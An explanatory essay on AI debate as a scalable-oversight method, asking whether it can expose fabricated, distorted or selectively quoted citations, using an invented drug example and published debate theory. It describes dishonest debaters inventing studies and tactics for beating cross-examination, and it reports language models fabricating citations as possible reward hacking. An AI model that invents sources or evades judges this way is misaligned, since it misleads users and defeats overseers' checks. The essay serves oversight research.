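# Can adversarial debate expose false appeals to authority?

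## What is AI debate, and what makes an appeal to authority false?

AI debate is a proposed method for training AI systems to give truthful answers. Two systems argue for competing answers to a question, a judge picks a winner, and the systems learn from the verdict. The judge is either a person or an AI model weaker than the debaters. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), while at OpenAI. They wanted to supervise systems that know far more than the people who question them, by having a second system of equal ability check them. Irving later told Quanta Magazine that debate began as a variant of a scheme for breaking hard questions into smaller ones that a model could answer honestly.

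A debater on almost any practical question will want to cite a source, such as a clinical trial, a court record or a survey. This is an appeal to authority, which means supporting a claim by saying that a source or expert asserts it. Most such appeals are harmless, and many are necessary. But a debater can also cite a study that does not exist, or misreport one that does, and the judge may have no way to check. It is far from obvious that the more truthful debater still wins when that happens.

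### How the game works

Irving and colleagues describe the simplest version of debate in five steps. Both debaters see the question. Each commits to an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won. Finally, the debaters receive a zero-sum reward, in which one's gain is the other's loss, so each does best by maximising its own chance of winning. The judge follows an instruction in ordinary language, and Irving and colleagues suggest "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

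The reward can also be a fraction. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google DeepMind model to play both a solver, Alice, and a critic, Bob, on mathematics problems. A weaker model judged each exchange eight times. If six of the eight verdicts went to Alice, she received 0.75 and Bob received 0.25.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a choice of holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply that would change the judge's mind, Bob wins. The debaters pick out the one line of argument that decides the question, so the judge never sees a full comparison of the two places. This keeps the debate short enough for a person to follow.

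But nothing else in the debate supports Bob's winning line, which is a claim about processing times at a passport office. The judge has to know it already, look it up, or take Bob's word for it. This makes it an external claim, meaning one whose truth nobody can work out from the debate transcript.

In the original game, both debaters choose their own answers and both may choose the true one, so neither has to lie. Experimenters often assign the sides instead, so that one debater has to defend a wrong answer. An honest debater defends the correct answer and asserts only what it believes, while a dishonest debater defends a wrong answer and says whatever helps it win.

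### Why anyone would train a system this way

People can supervise some tasks by demonstration, such as picking up a block for a robot to copy. Other tasks they cannot perform but can still judge, such as a backflip by an oddly shaped robot. Debate is for tasks that people can neither demonstrate nor judge by looking at the finished answer. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* gives the example of a long AI-written report on public policy or scientific experiments, which the people who asked for it lack the science to assess. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight.

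*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller hypothetical example, in which an AI agent carries out a social science research project. The agent might calculate hundreds of statistics for different subgroups, then write up the most surprising one as if it had always meant to study it. A reader of the finished paper could easily miss this. A second system with the same skills and a reward for finding faults is more likely to notice, and can then point the judge to the exact place.

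Debate is primarily a training method. Irving and colleagues call alignment, the task of getting a system to act as people want, a "training-time problem", because a system's incentives are hard to repair once it has learned them. The debates take place during training, and afterwards the system can answer the question without an opponent or judge. In a post on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton's team says it aims to train the best possible model, and that staging a debate when the model is used is a different project. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) allows for some proportion of bad outputs, and suggests that debate training might be enough where a small number of mistakes is acceptable.

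The model carries into deployment whatever citation habits won over the judge in training, and no opponent is there to object to them. Slow citation checks are less of a problem during training, though, because no user is waiting for the result.

### The hope that lying is harder

All of this depends on a claim by Irving and colleagues: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat the claim as empirical, true in some settings and perhaps false in others.

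"AI Safety via Debate" illustrates the reasoning behind debate with a small game. Two people look at a photograph that the judge cannot see and argue about whether it shows a cat or a dog. Alice truthfully says that a certain spot is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, says the spot is a blade of grass. Alice points out that grass would continue above or below the spot, so Bob needs another lie to explain why it doesn't. A lie has to be consistent with everything around it, so an opponent can expose it by finding a single inconsistency.

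Irving and colleagues support the claim with a theorem from complexity theory about what a limited judge could decide if both debaters played perfectly. Experiments since then have given mixed results, including the one stated in the title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). The doubt that matters most for citations appeared early, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which questions whether the assumption holds "outside domains of easily fact-checkable statements".

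Bob's claim about the blade of grass was a weak lie because both players could see the surrounding facts in the photograph. A statistic from a distant hospital has few such facts around it, so a debater who makes one up can choose a number that contradicts nothing else in the transcript.

### Why debaters cite sources at all

One response would be to forbid citations, and a near-ban is workable in mathematics. Kenton and colleagues instructed their judge to accept standard facts from an undergraduate degree, but to mark a solution as incorrect if it relied on an advanced theorem, a paper or a blog post without a complete proof. They also warned the judge that Alice "might attempt to cite non-existent results as facts". An honest solver loses fairly little under this rule, because she can write out the proof instead of citing it.

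Medical questions usually can't be settled by reasoning alone. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the claim that homemade cloth masks block bacterial and viral aerosols less well than surgical ones. That claim rests on measurements that debaters can't reproduce during a debate, so a debater who defends the true answer has to report what other people observed. Rahman and colleagues accordingly gave their debaters reference sources and had them argue from citations. In Li and colleagues' example, too, the argument breaks down into claims of the form "this paper is correct and supports the conclusion". A ban on sources would leave an honest debater unable to argue most questions about medicine, history or economics.

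So the judge needs to tell good reliance on testimony from bad. Logic textbooks have long listed the appeal to authority, or *argumentum ad verecundiam*, among the fallacies. In the usual form described in *The Ad Verecundiam Fallacy and Appeals to Expert Testimony* (2006), the arguer concludes that a claim is true because someone who is not an expert on it says so. When the person is an expert, the inference is reasonable but falls short of proof, since even the best experts can be wrong. LibreTexts' *Evaluating Claims to Expertise* describes this inference as often inductively strong, and stronger the better the authority and the more the authorities agree.

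The argumentation theorist Douglas Walton turned the distinction into a list of questions for the listener. *Expert Authority and Ad Verecundiam Arguments* (2010) reproduces several: how credible is this person as an expert, is the claim in the person's own field, and what did the person assert? These questions are sensible, but they all assume that the expert exists, which is the first thing to check when a language model cites one.

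### Compound K, and four kinds of false appeal

To illustrate the differences, in an invented case two debaters disagree about whether a drug, compound K, lowers hospital readmissions, the number of patients who return to hospital after discharge. The drug does not lower them, and the honest debater says so. The dishonest debater claims that it does, citing "a 2019 registry study of 4,112 patients" in which readmissions fell by 31%. (A registry study uses records that hospitals already collect, not data from a new trial.) In version one of the case, the study does not exist, while in version two it exists but readmissions did not fall in it. The judge reads the same sentence in both versions and cannot open the study in either.

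The same debater could mislead the judge in other ways, and each calls for a different check.

| Kind of false appeal | What is wrong | With compound K | What a check has to establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citation | The source does not exist | Version one: nobody carried out the study | That there is no such study anywhere |
| Distorted citation | The source is real but does not support the claim | Version two: the authors found no fall | What the study's results are |
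| Selective quotation | The words are genuine, and the missing context changes their meaning | The debater quotes a fall among patients under 50 and omits the result for everyone | What the rest of the source contains |
| Irrelevant expertise | The source is real and makes the claim, but has no competence on the point | A famous surgeon who has never studied readmissions recommends the drug | What the person knows about this subject |

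Selective quotation is a form of distortion, but it has its own row because a common safeguard doesn't catch it. Software can confirm that a passage appears word for word in a source, but a misleading excerpt will also pass that check. Rahman and colleagues list "selective evidence" among the ways a capable model could manipulate a judge.

To show that a citation is fabricated, a checker has to establish that the source doesn't exist. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) needed a set of questions that no real citation could answer. He compared each candidate title with four databases of papers and court cases, rejected any title with even a near match, and then checked for papers with a similar meaning under a different title. A distorted citation takes less searching, since the checker has to find and read only one document. Fabrication can also be hard to distinguish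 from carelessness. Naboulsi treats a wrong detail in a reference as an ordinary error if the reference still points to the intended work, and as a fabrication if it identifies a different one.

Language models fabricate citations, and asking them for sources can make it worse. Naboulsi asked twelve openly available model versions 900 questions on law, science and medicine. Some were base models, trained only to predict text, and others had gone through post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. Asking for citations sharply raised the fabrication rate in the post-trained models but not in the base models, and the two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points. He also trained a simple scoring model on the surface features of citations, without information about whether the cited works existed. It scored the post-trained output higher 86% of the time, because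 that output cited more.

Naboulsi's verdict on whether reward causes the habit is "possibly, but not proven", since the models could have produced the same numbers just by following the request, and they were much smaller than frontier models. Still, his scoring model is uncomfortably similar to a debate judge who cannot look anything up. Such a judge gives an invented study as much weight as a real one unless the opponent can expose it.

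A debater can also give a false citation without lying. Naboulsi does not claim that his models meant to deceive anyone, and a debater may well believe that a study it made up is real. This matters because the hope is that debate will expose liars. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) makes the general point that a debater who sincerely believes a wrong answer could argue for it as effectively as its opponent argues for the right one. Whether a citation is false depends on the source and the claim, not on what the debater believes, so a judge who looks for signs of bad faith may find none even when the citation is false.

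### Cheap, costly and impossible checks

The damage a false citation does depends heavily on how hard it is to look up, and there are three conditions to distinguish.

A check is easy when the judge can make it during the debate with almost no effort or expense. For example, the registry study might be free online, with the result in its summary. An easy check can help the judge even when nobody makes it. In the photograph game, each player may reveal one pixel to the judge. If Alice lies about a pixel's colour, Bob can reveal that pixel and win, so if he leaves it covered, he effectively admits that she told the truth.

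Some checks are within the judge's ability but take too much time or effort to make every time. For example, a statistician might need a day with the study's tables to see that the 31% is not there. Even short checks add up in training, which involves many debates. Spending ten minutes checking one citation in each of a hundred thousand debates would take nearly 17,000 hours. Naboulsi observes that most training and evaluation pipelines skip citation checks for this reason.

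A check is impossible during the debate when no effort by the judge would produce the evidence in time. The article may be behind a paywall the judge can't get past, the hospital may have kept the patient records private or destroyed them, or the evidence may be a result that only a new trial lasting years could repeat. Destroyed records can never be checked, but someone could buy the article next week or repeat the trial by the end of the decade, and a training process could in principle correct its reward then.

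Irving and colleagues were aware of this limit. They let debaters reveal pieces of a source too large for the judge to read, but only if the revealed material is not a lie. Without that condition, they say, the debate would be like one over whether a coin landed heads or tails when the judge never sees the coin. The judge in the compound K case is in much the same position.

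## Why does debate theory assume that the final claim can be checked?

In theory, debate works because two debaters can start with a question far too big for the judge and narrow their disagreement step by step to one small claim that the judge can settle alone. This is called the leaf claim because it sits at the end of one branch of a tree of possible arguments. If the judge gets this claim right, the honest debater wins the whole debate.

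### Splitting a dispute

Irving and colleagues explain the procedure with prime numbers, whole numbers above 1 that only 1 and themselves divide evenly. Counting all the primes below a huge number takes a very long time, but testing whether one number is prime is comparatively quick. So the debaters narrow their dispute about the total to a dispute about a single number, which the judge can test without doing the count.

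For example, suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes up to 16. There are only six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13).

1. Alice has to say how many primes are in each half of the range. She says four from 1 to 8, which is true, and three from 9 to 16, which is false.
2. Bob picks the false half. Alice splits it again, and says two from 9 to 12 and one from 13 to 16.
3. Bob picks 9 to 12. Alice says one from 9 to 10 and one from 11 to 12.
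4. Bob picks 9 to 10. Alice says that 9 is prime and 10 is not.
5. Bob picks 9. The judge divides it by 3, and Alice loses.

Alice can choose which half to miscount, but she can't give true counts for both, because they would add up to six. If she had said six at the start, all her later counts could have been true and Bob would have had nothing to attack. Each round halves the range, so a range of a million numbers takes only about twenty rounds.

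For this to work, the judge has to confirm that the parts add up to the whole, which takes only addition. Bob has to know which half is false, and he may not if Alice's argument is obfuscated, with a flaw he can't locate. Finally, the judge has to be right about the 9.

### The PSPACE result

Irving and colleagues turn the idea into a theorem by replacing the human judge with a computer program, H, that runs in polynomial time. This means its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. Theorists usually treat such programs as the practical ones. The debaters have unlimited computing power.

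Working alone, H can answer only the questions it can solve itself. If Alice supplies a solution x, H can also confirm solutions it could not have found. If Bob may then reply with an objection y, H can help answer still harder questions. Alice now wins only if she has some x that H accepts whatever y Bob chooses. In symbols, the answer to the question q is yes if ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y).

Longer debates make longer chains of "there is" and "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can answer every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. These include perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns, and the prime-counting problem.

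A textbook theorem lets us rewrite any PSPACE question as a chain of this kind, ending in a polynomial-time test H. The chain is a debate in which Alice makes the "there is" choices, Bob makes the "for every" choices, and H determines the winner. The proof relies on a correct judge at this last step, and H can't be wrong there because the chain defines the right answer by what H accepts. The theorem guarantees that a suitable H exists for each problem, but it gives no reason to think that a human judge resembles it.

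Suppose that H's only mistake is to judge 9 prime. Alice now wins by falsely claiming seven. If she says six, Bob steers the debate to the 9 and beats her. Both debaters still play perfectly, but the winning answer is now the count of numbers that H calls prime. One wrong leaf in sixteen is enough to reverse the result, because a good player will steer the debate to it.

Irving and colleagues describe their complexity results as "analogies only". Later theory has reduced how much the judge has to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that, for a class of problems slightly larger than PSPACE, the number of places in the transcript that a judge must look at need only grow with the logarithm of the question's length. This saves a great deal of human time, but the verdict then depends on very few judgements.

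### When the leaf is a study's result

Suppose the opponent in the compound K case disputes the 31% fall in readmissions. The citing debater then has to split the figure. It might say that half of the study's 4,112 patients took the drug, and that 20% of those who took it returned to hospital, compared with 29% of the others. The judge can confirm that 20 is about 31% less than 29. The opponent then disputes the 20%, so the citing debater divides the treated patients into two groups and gives a figure for each. After about a dozen rounds, the two sides are arguing about whether one patient returned to hospital.

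Irving and colleagues expected debates about statistics to narrow to a single item. To settle the average of a large data set, for example, debaters would work down through smaller and smaller subsets.

Narrowing the dispute helped with the primes because a single number is easier to test than a range, and the judge could test 9 without help. It doesn't help here. If the hospital's records are closed, the judge can't see even one patient's entry. If the study doesn't exist, the debater can invent a patient as easily as a percentage, and only has to make sure the invented subtotals add up.

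A judge can sometimes settle a question about an unfamiliar subject. Irving and colleagues imagine a judge who knows nothing about category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics. The debaters, Alice and Bob, agree that a certain "free functor" is the "left adjoint" of a "forgetful functor", that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. The judge can see that the free functor must then be unique too, without knowing what any of these terms mean. If Bob had disputed one of the premises, Alice could have proved it from the definitions. But nobody can prove the result of a registry study from definitions, because it depends on what happened to the patients.

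Irving and colleagues avoided this problem in their own experiment. Two programs argued about which handwritten digit an image showed, using revealed pixels that they could not fake. After six pixels, the judge program was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% when it saw six random pixels. The result is encouraging for debates with reliable evidence, but the experiment had no equivalent of a false citation.

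A later OpenAI team ran debates between people and excluded questions that rested on evidence alone. In *Writeup* (2020), Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report that they wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time, after at most ten minutes. As in the theory, the verdict was supposed to depend on "a very narrow, specific claim". They took their questions from a book of physics puzzles, one of which is whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. A debater who understands floating objects can explain the answer from principles that the judge can follow.

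For one question about slinkies, the coiled-spring toys, videos showed beyond doubt what a slinky does, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily find a convincing explanation of why. The team decided to avoid such questions because it did not expect debate to work for a debater who could say only "I don't know why this is the case but I have empirical evidence".

This was a sensible choice because they wanted to find the easiest questions on which debate should work and didn't, so that they could see exactly what was going wrong. But much medical knowledge has the form they excluded, since doctors often know from trials that a drug works without fully understanding why.

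### Facts as oracle queries

Theorists have since included outside facts in the mathematics by using an oracle, a black box that answers a question in one step, with its workings hidden. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) uses an oracle to represent human judgement, as well as search results, camera observations and the output of other software. Looking up the registry study would be an oracle query.

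Without an oracle (a black box that computations can consult), a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time judge of any true PSPACE statement, with no opponent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that this theorem is false once an oracle is added. The theorem's method turns the statement into algebra and tests the prover at random points, most of which mean nothing in the original problem. A person's opinion or a hospital record has no value at such a point, so the judge can't carry out the test.

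The debate theorem still holds with an oracle, because H can consult the oracle when it rules on the leaf. Theorists say that such a result "relativises". This is an advantage of having two competing debaters, though there may be other ways to handle oracles. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies single-prover protocols for computations that use oracles.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wanted to make debate less demanding. In the 2018 theory, an honest debater might need an impossible amount of computing time. In their version, it needs only a little more than it would take to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited time. The judge makes a fixed number of oracle queries, however long the computation is. In the simplest protocol, Alice writes out all her work, Bob names a step that he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. (This protocol also allows cross-examination,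 in which the participants can question separate copies of a debater.)

The main example is a review of the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice searches for studies, drops those with clear flaws, keeps only randomised trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, and then runs the statistics. Bob follows every step. Suppose Alice drops a study and estimates a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, human raters judge whether the study has a clear flaw. Alice wins if the share who say it does is close enough to 75%, and otherwise Bob wins.

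A fabricated citation should do badly in this game. If Alice added an invented trial to her list, Bob could object to that line, and the judge could repeat the search. Even a slow check might be practical if each debate needed only a few. However, a constant number of queries is not always small. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a formula for how many human judgements their protocol needs when people's answers vary. Even if a shift in those answers could move the conclusion by no more than the same amount, the formula gives a number in the millions. Such figures come from the requirements of a proof and are a poor guide to how many judgements would be needed in practice.

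All of this requires the judge to have access to the oracle. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give access to both the debaters and the judge. The debaters' access represents what the models have learned about human judgement, and the judge's access means asking actual people. This is reasonable for human opinion, since a model can learn to predict what people would say and the judge can ask them. But a debater that has never seen a closed hospital record may have no way to predict what is in it, and the judge has nobody to ask. The protocol requires the judge to make at least one query at the disputed step, and in this case the judge can't make any. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the theory's subject as computations "where each step in the computation can be judged by humans", and reporting what a closed record contains isn't such a step.

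### Judges who are sometimes wrong

Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if the oracle answers some questions wrongly. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, outlines a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The sketch explicitly assumes "good human input", meaning that the human verdicts used in training, or a model's simulation of them, reward correct answers reliably enough.

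The sketch compares debate with an imaginary procedure, M, that is too large to run. M would set out every possible argument and counterargument and ask simulated human judges about the final claim in each line of argument. Debate is a shortcut to M's answer. UK AISI had in mind a newer form, prover-estimator debate, which *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) introduced to deal with obfuscated arguments. But a better shortcut to M's answer doesn't correct M's mistakes. If the judges in M can't tell whether the registry study is real, a debate that reproduces M's answer perfectly won't settle the question either.

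UK AISI therefore needs evidence that human verdicts do not err too much in a consistent direction, and that the simulation doesn't add large errors. It expects random errors to average out during training. It suggests measuring the other errors through trial debates in fields such as mathematics, where researchers know the right answers, but warns that good results there may not carry over to other fields. It expects good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the argument.

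The sketch mainly discusses biases, emotional appeals and failures of reasoning. A judge unaffected by any of these could still be unable to open a source. The resulting errors may not average out. If a judge tends to believe citations with precise numbers, the mistake always favours the debater that invents such numbers, and training will reward it for doing so.

UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) proposes a debate that could tolerate some of these errors. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Alice argues for a claim and Bob argues against it. Bob may choose up to a fraction ε of the questions and replace the human answers with his own. If Alice can still win, her argument doesn't depend on any small group of answers that might be wrong.

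Bob could use this power against the registry study if it were fabricated, but he could also use it against a genuine one. A reader commenting on the post raises the more general worry that the answers bearing on one question may be a tiny fraction of all possible answers, so Bob could replace all of them. For example, the questions anyone might ask about compound K are a tiny part of medicine. If Bob can choose which answers to replace after seeing the topic, an honest Alice might lose no matter how many real studies she cites.

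UK AISI itself raises another problem, that of measuring the fraction. People may make few mistakes on the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters may steer them towards unusual questions on which they often go wrong. This is a serious problem for citations. Suppose a survey finds that judges are right about 99 of every 100 citations in ordinary use. A dishonest debater has reason to look for citations like the one they get wrong, so the survey is a poor guide to how often judges would be right in a debate.

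### Two worlds with the same transcript

A short calculation shows how much the judge loses when it can't check the final claim. Suppose the debate about compound K depends entirely on whether the registry study is real. In world 1, the study is real, the debater citing it reports it correctly, and the critic who calls it an invention is lying. In world 2, the citing debater made the study up and the critic is honest. Each debater uses exactly the same words in both worlds.

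Since the judge reads the same transcript either way, it has the same probability of siding with the citing debater in both worlds. Call this probability v, and let p be the probability, before the debate, that the source is real. The judge is right if it backs the citing debater in world 1 or the critic in world 2, so its accuracy is

pv + (1 − p)(1 − v).

The judge's accuracy is a weighted average of p and 1 − p, with weights v and 1 − v, so it can't be higher than the larger of the two. If 70% of such sources are real, a judge that always believes them is right 70% of the time, while a judge that believes them 70% of the time is right only 58% of the time. If half the sources are real, every policy gives 50%. The judge could do equally well without reading the debate.

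Extra rounds don't help if the debaters still sound the same in both worlds. Barnes and colleagues told their judges to assume that exactly one debater was trying to be honest, but this doesn't help either. The assumption is true in the compound K debate, and the judge still doesn't know which debater it is.

The effect on training is worse than the loss of accuracy. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, the citing debater's expected reward is v whether the study is real or invented, and the critic's is 1 − v whether its objection is true or false. The reward therefore gives neither debater a reason to be honest, and inventing a study is usually less work than finding one.

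The calculation depends on assumptions that can fail. The most demanding is that the transcripts are identical, which requires the liar to know what an honest debater would say and the honest debater to have nothing to say that the liar couldn't copy. The calculation also assumes that the judge knows nothing relevant beyond the transcript and p, and that there is no other evidence on the question. If the debaters could point to a second trial that the judge could open, they might settle the question without the registry study. Finally, the calculation assumes that no later check would change the reward. A liar who expected such a check might not lie, and then the two transcripts would differ.

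It also treats p as fixed, but training could change it. If debaters keep winning with invented studies, they will invent more of them. A judge that kept believing every citation would then be right less and less often.

In practice, a liar's imitation may be good but imperfect. Suppose something in the transcript makes the judge more likely, by a probability difference of d, to side with the citing debater when the source is real than when it is fake. The judge's accuracy can then be as high as the larger of p and 1 − p, plus d times the smaller. If p is 70% and d is 20 percentage points, the maximum rises from 70% to 76%. To reach the 90% that Barnes and colleagues wanted, d would have to be about 67 points.

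## What can an honest debater do against a source nobody can open?

If the transcript reads the same whether or not the registry study is real, the judge can only guess. So the honest debater needs a move that a liar attacking a real study couldn't copy. The honest debater can deny that the study exists, point to traces it should have left, argue that the conclusion wouldn't follow even if the study were real, or build a case that doesn't need the study. If the rules allow, it can also cross-examine its opponent.

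In the simplest form of debate, an honest debater may have to choose between arguing that the study is fake and arguing that its design is flawed. Irving and colleagues want each debate to follow a single line of argument, and a debater that switches to another line admits defeat.

### Denial and missing traces

The honest debater has to dispute the study, even though a flat denial proves nothing, since a liar could make it too. Barnes and colleagues told their judges to accept as true any claim that both debaters agree on, so a debater that doesn't dispute the study has in effect conceded it.

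An honest debater does better to name something else that would exist if the study did and that the judge can open, such as a registration. Researchers normally enter a clinical trial in a public database before it starts, so a missing entry would count heavily against an alleged trial. It counts for less here because the alleged study uses existing hospital records, and such studies often go unregistered.

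Later papers are more useful. A study of 4,112 patients that found a 31% fall in readmissions ought to appear in reviews of the drug. Suppose 70% of such citations are real, and a later review would mention a real study of this size 80% of the time. If the judge finds no mention of the study in the review, the probability that it is real drops from 70% to about 32%.

The patient count could show that the study isn't real as described. If half the patients took compound K, that makes 2,056 people, but the manufacturer's public accounts might show that doctors had prescribed it to only 1,400 people by the end of 2018.

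All of this works best against a careless liar. A liar that reads the accounts first will claim 900 patients instead of 4,112 and place the study in a minor journal that reviewers could easily have missed. The honest side still gains something, since a small, obscure study persuades less than a large, prominent one.

If the study exists but the debater has misreported its result, looking for missing traces will backfire, because the judge will find the citations and a plausible patient count and trust the study more. But a later review may state the result, and if it reports that the study found no benefit, that would expose the lie.

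### Arguing around the source

The honest debater can also accept the study for the sake of argument and attack the inference drawn from it. A registry study compares patients whose doctors chose the drug with patients whose doctors didn't, and the first group may have been healthier to begin with. Patients who have died can't be readmitted, so a drug that killed people could also lower readmissions. The judge can follow both points without opening the source, and they apply whether the study was invented or misreported.

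A debater that fabricates sources can invent better evidence. If judges learn to discount registry studies, training will favour debaters that make up randomised trials with the deaths properly counted. A debater that distorts a real study has less freedom, because it would have to misreport the design as well as the result, which gives its opponent more to contradict.

The honest debater can sometimes attack another of the opponent's arguments instead of the study. If the dishonest debater also gives a false account of how the drug works, for example, the honest one can refute that. Irving and colleagues say that exposing a flaw in one argument should be enough to win, even if the opponent gave several. But they admit that human judges may find this rule unintuitive and go on believing the more convincing argument. In this case, that is likely to be the statistic from 4,112 patients.

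Finally, the honest debater can build a separate case. If a randomised trial of compound K with 900 patients were free to read online and had found no difference in readmissions, the honest debater should probably lead with it. Barnes and colleagues noticed that honest debaters seemed to do worse when they spent the debate attacking a compelling dishonest case than when they built their own, and they changed their rules to require both sides to build one.

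This requires other evidence on the same question, which the judge must be able to open. For a rare disease with a single closed registry, there may be no such evidence. Even where it exists, a judge may reason that 4,112 patients outweigh 900, and a fabricator can always claim a larger study.

### How cross-examination works

In *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a former competitive debater says cross-examination is where a team can expose bad citations. A human debater being questioned has heard everything said so far and can adjust their answers to fit. Experimenters can deny an AI debater this advantage by questioning a copy of it from earlier in the debate.

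The rules that Barnes and colleagues wrote work like this:

1. A debater picks something its opponent wrote earlier and asks a question about it, in at most 200 characters.
2. The system makes a copy of the opponent as it was immediately after writing that text. The copy has seen none of the later moves.
3. The copy answers, also in at most 200 characters.
4. The questioner may ask a moderate number of times, such as ten, and choose which answer to show the judge.
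5. The question and answer go into the transcript in place of an argument.

This is easy to arrange with language models. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that one can run several copies of a model, or query the same model with the earlier messages removed from its context.

Barnes and colleagues designed the method to deal with ambiguity, not false sources. In one of their physics debates, about a melting iceberg with air trapped inside it, the dishonest debater sometimes used "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone and sometimes the ice and the air together. Each step of its argument was true on one of these readings, but neither reading made every step true. Under cross-examination, its copies have to say which reading they mean. If they all give the same one, the honest debater attacks the step that this reading makes false, and if they give different ones, the honest debater shows the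 judge the contradiction.

Some evidence suggests that an honest debater does better when the liar has to commit to a specific claim. In the handwritten-digit experiment by Irving and colleagues, the honest player won 85.2% of games with four revealed pixels when the liar had to name its false digit at the start. That fell to 59.7% when the liar didn't have to commit and won if the judge chose any wrong digit. But the pixels were genuine, so even a liar that had committed to a digit had to contend with real evidence.

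Using cross-examination on citations extends its original purpose. Unlike the argument about the iceberg, which had no consistent version, an invented study can be perfectly consistent.

### Questioning the registry study

Suppose the dishonest debater invented the study and made up the details as it went along. The judge can confirm that compound K went on sale in January 2016. The honest debater asks three questions of copies of its opponent, saved just after the opponent first cited the study.

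| Question | One copy's answer | Another copy's answer |
|---|---|---|
| How many hospitals supplied records? | 14 | 22 |
| When did the patients leave hospital? | Between 2014 and 2016 | Between 2016 and 2018 |
| Which patients did the authors exclude? | Everyone over 75 | Nobody because of age, and patients over 80 benefited most |

The answers about exclusions are the most damaging, because the judge needs no medical knowledge to see that they can't both be right. The dates are also useful, because nobody who left hospital in 2014 could have taken a drug that went on sale in 2016. If the honest debater had raised the launch date before asking its opponent directly, the opponent would have picked later dates. The copies come from a point in the debate before the launch date came up, so they can't adjust their answers to fit it.

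A more careful liar makes up the details of the whole study in its private notes before mentioning it: 14 hospitals, patients discharged between 2016 and 2018, nobody under 18. Every copy has these notes, so they all give the same answers. Barnes and colleagues expected debaters to commit to their arguments in advance like this, and hoped the honest debater could then point directly to the flaw. Here the flaw is that the study doesn't exist, which the judge still has no way to see.

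The liar may not need notes, because its copies are the same model and might all guess the same natural-sounding number of hospitals, even though they can't communicate. Barnes and colleagues noticed a related oddity in their rules, which reward a debater for coordinating with its own copies while staying unpredictable to its opponent, even though the opponent is also a copy. They suspected that the game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that both sides would want to keep, and that training on it could be unstable.

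A prepared story is risky for the liar, because each new detail may leave traces that the honest debater can check. If the copies name the 14 hospitals, the judge may be able to find out whether those hospitals existed and prescribed the drug. Cross-examination is therefore much stronger when the judge can look up some of the answers. The liar's best reply is that the registry kept its hospitals anonymous, as some real registries do. Barnes and colleagues argue that a debater which won't commit to a claim shouldn't be able to use that claim later. That rule doesn't limit the liar much, since it only needs the 31% figure and will commit to it.

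Contradictions don't prove that a debater invented its source either, because an honest debater citing a genuine study from memory will sometimes get a detail wrong. If each copy of the debater misstates the number of hospitals 5% of the time, independently of the others, then the opponent has a 40% chance of getting at least one wrong answer in ten attempts. The rules let the opponent choose which answer to show, so the judge might take an honest slip for a lie. It would be fairer to show all ten answers, so the judge could see whether only one differs or they all disagree.

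*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a slightly different version, in which a debater can erase its opponent's memory of the debate and then ask it whether a proposition is true. The honest debater could ask whether the registry study exists. With no memory of which side it is on, the opponent has less reason to lie. However, a model trained to defend its citations may say yes to every such question, and a model that mistakes a study it invented for one it remembers will say yes without lying.

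Nor does cross-examination replace looking things up. In the protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the judge still has to check the disputed step.

### When the source is real but misreported

A distorted citation is easier to refute than a fabricated one, because the honest debater can quote the real source, while an invented study has no text to quote. If the registry study exists and reports that readmissions did not differ between the groups, quoting that finding would end the argument.

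But the judge needs a reason to believe the honest debater's quotation. Otherwise the dishonest debater can make up its own, and the judge has two conflicting quotations attributed to a paper it can't open.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) handles this with software. The debaters argued about a story that the judge couldn't read. They marked their quotations, and a program removed punctuation and capitalization from both the quotations and the text, compared them, and labelled each quotation verified or unverified. This was reasonable for stories, but it could be dangerous for statistics. If a program deletes the decimal point and the percent sign, "3.1%" and "31%" both become "31", and a tenfold exaggeration passes as a verified quote.

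A more careful program could make many distorted citations fairly easy to expose. The judge wouldn't have to open the paper, as long as it trusted software that could. A publisher might allow this for a paywalled article, but no software can read records that a hospital has destroyed. The program would also help much less with fabrication, because it would find no match for either an invented study or a genuine one missing from its library.

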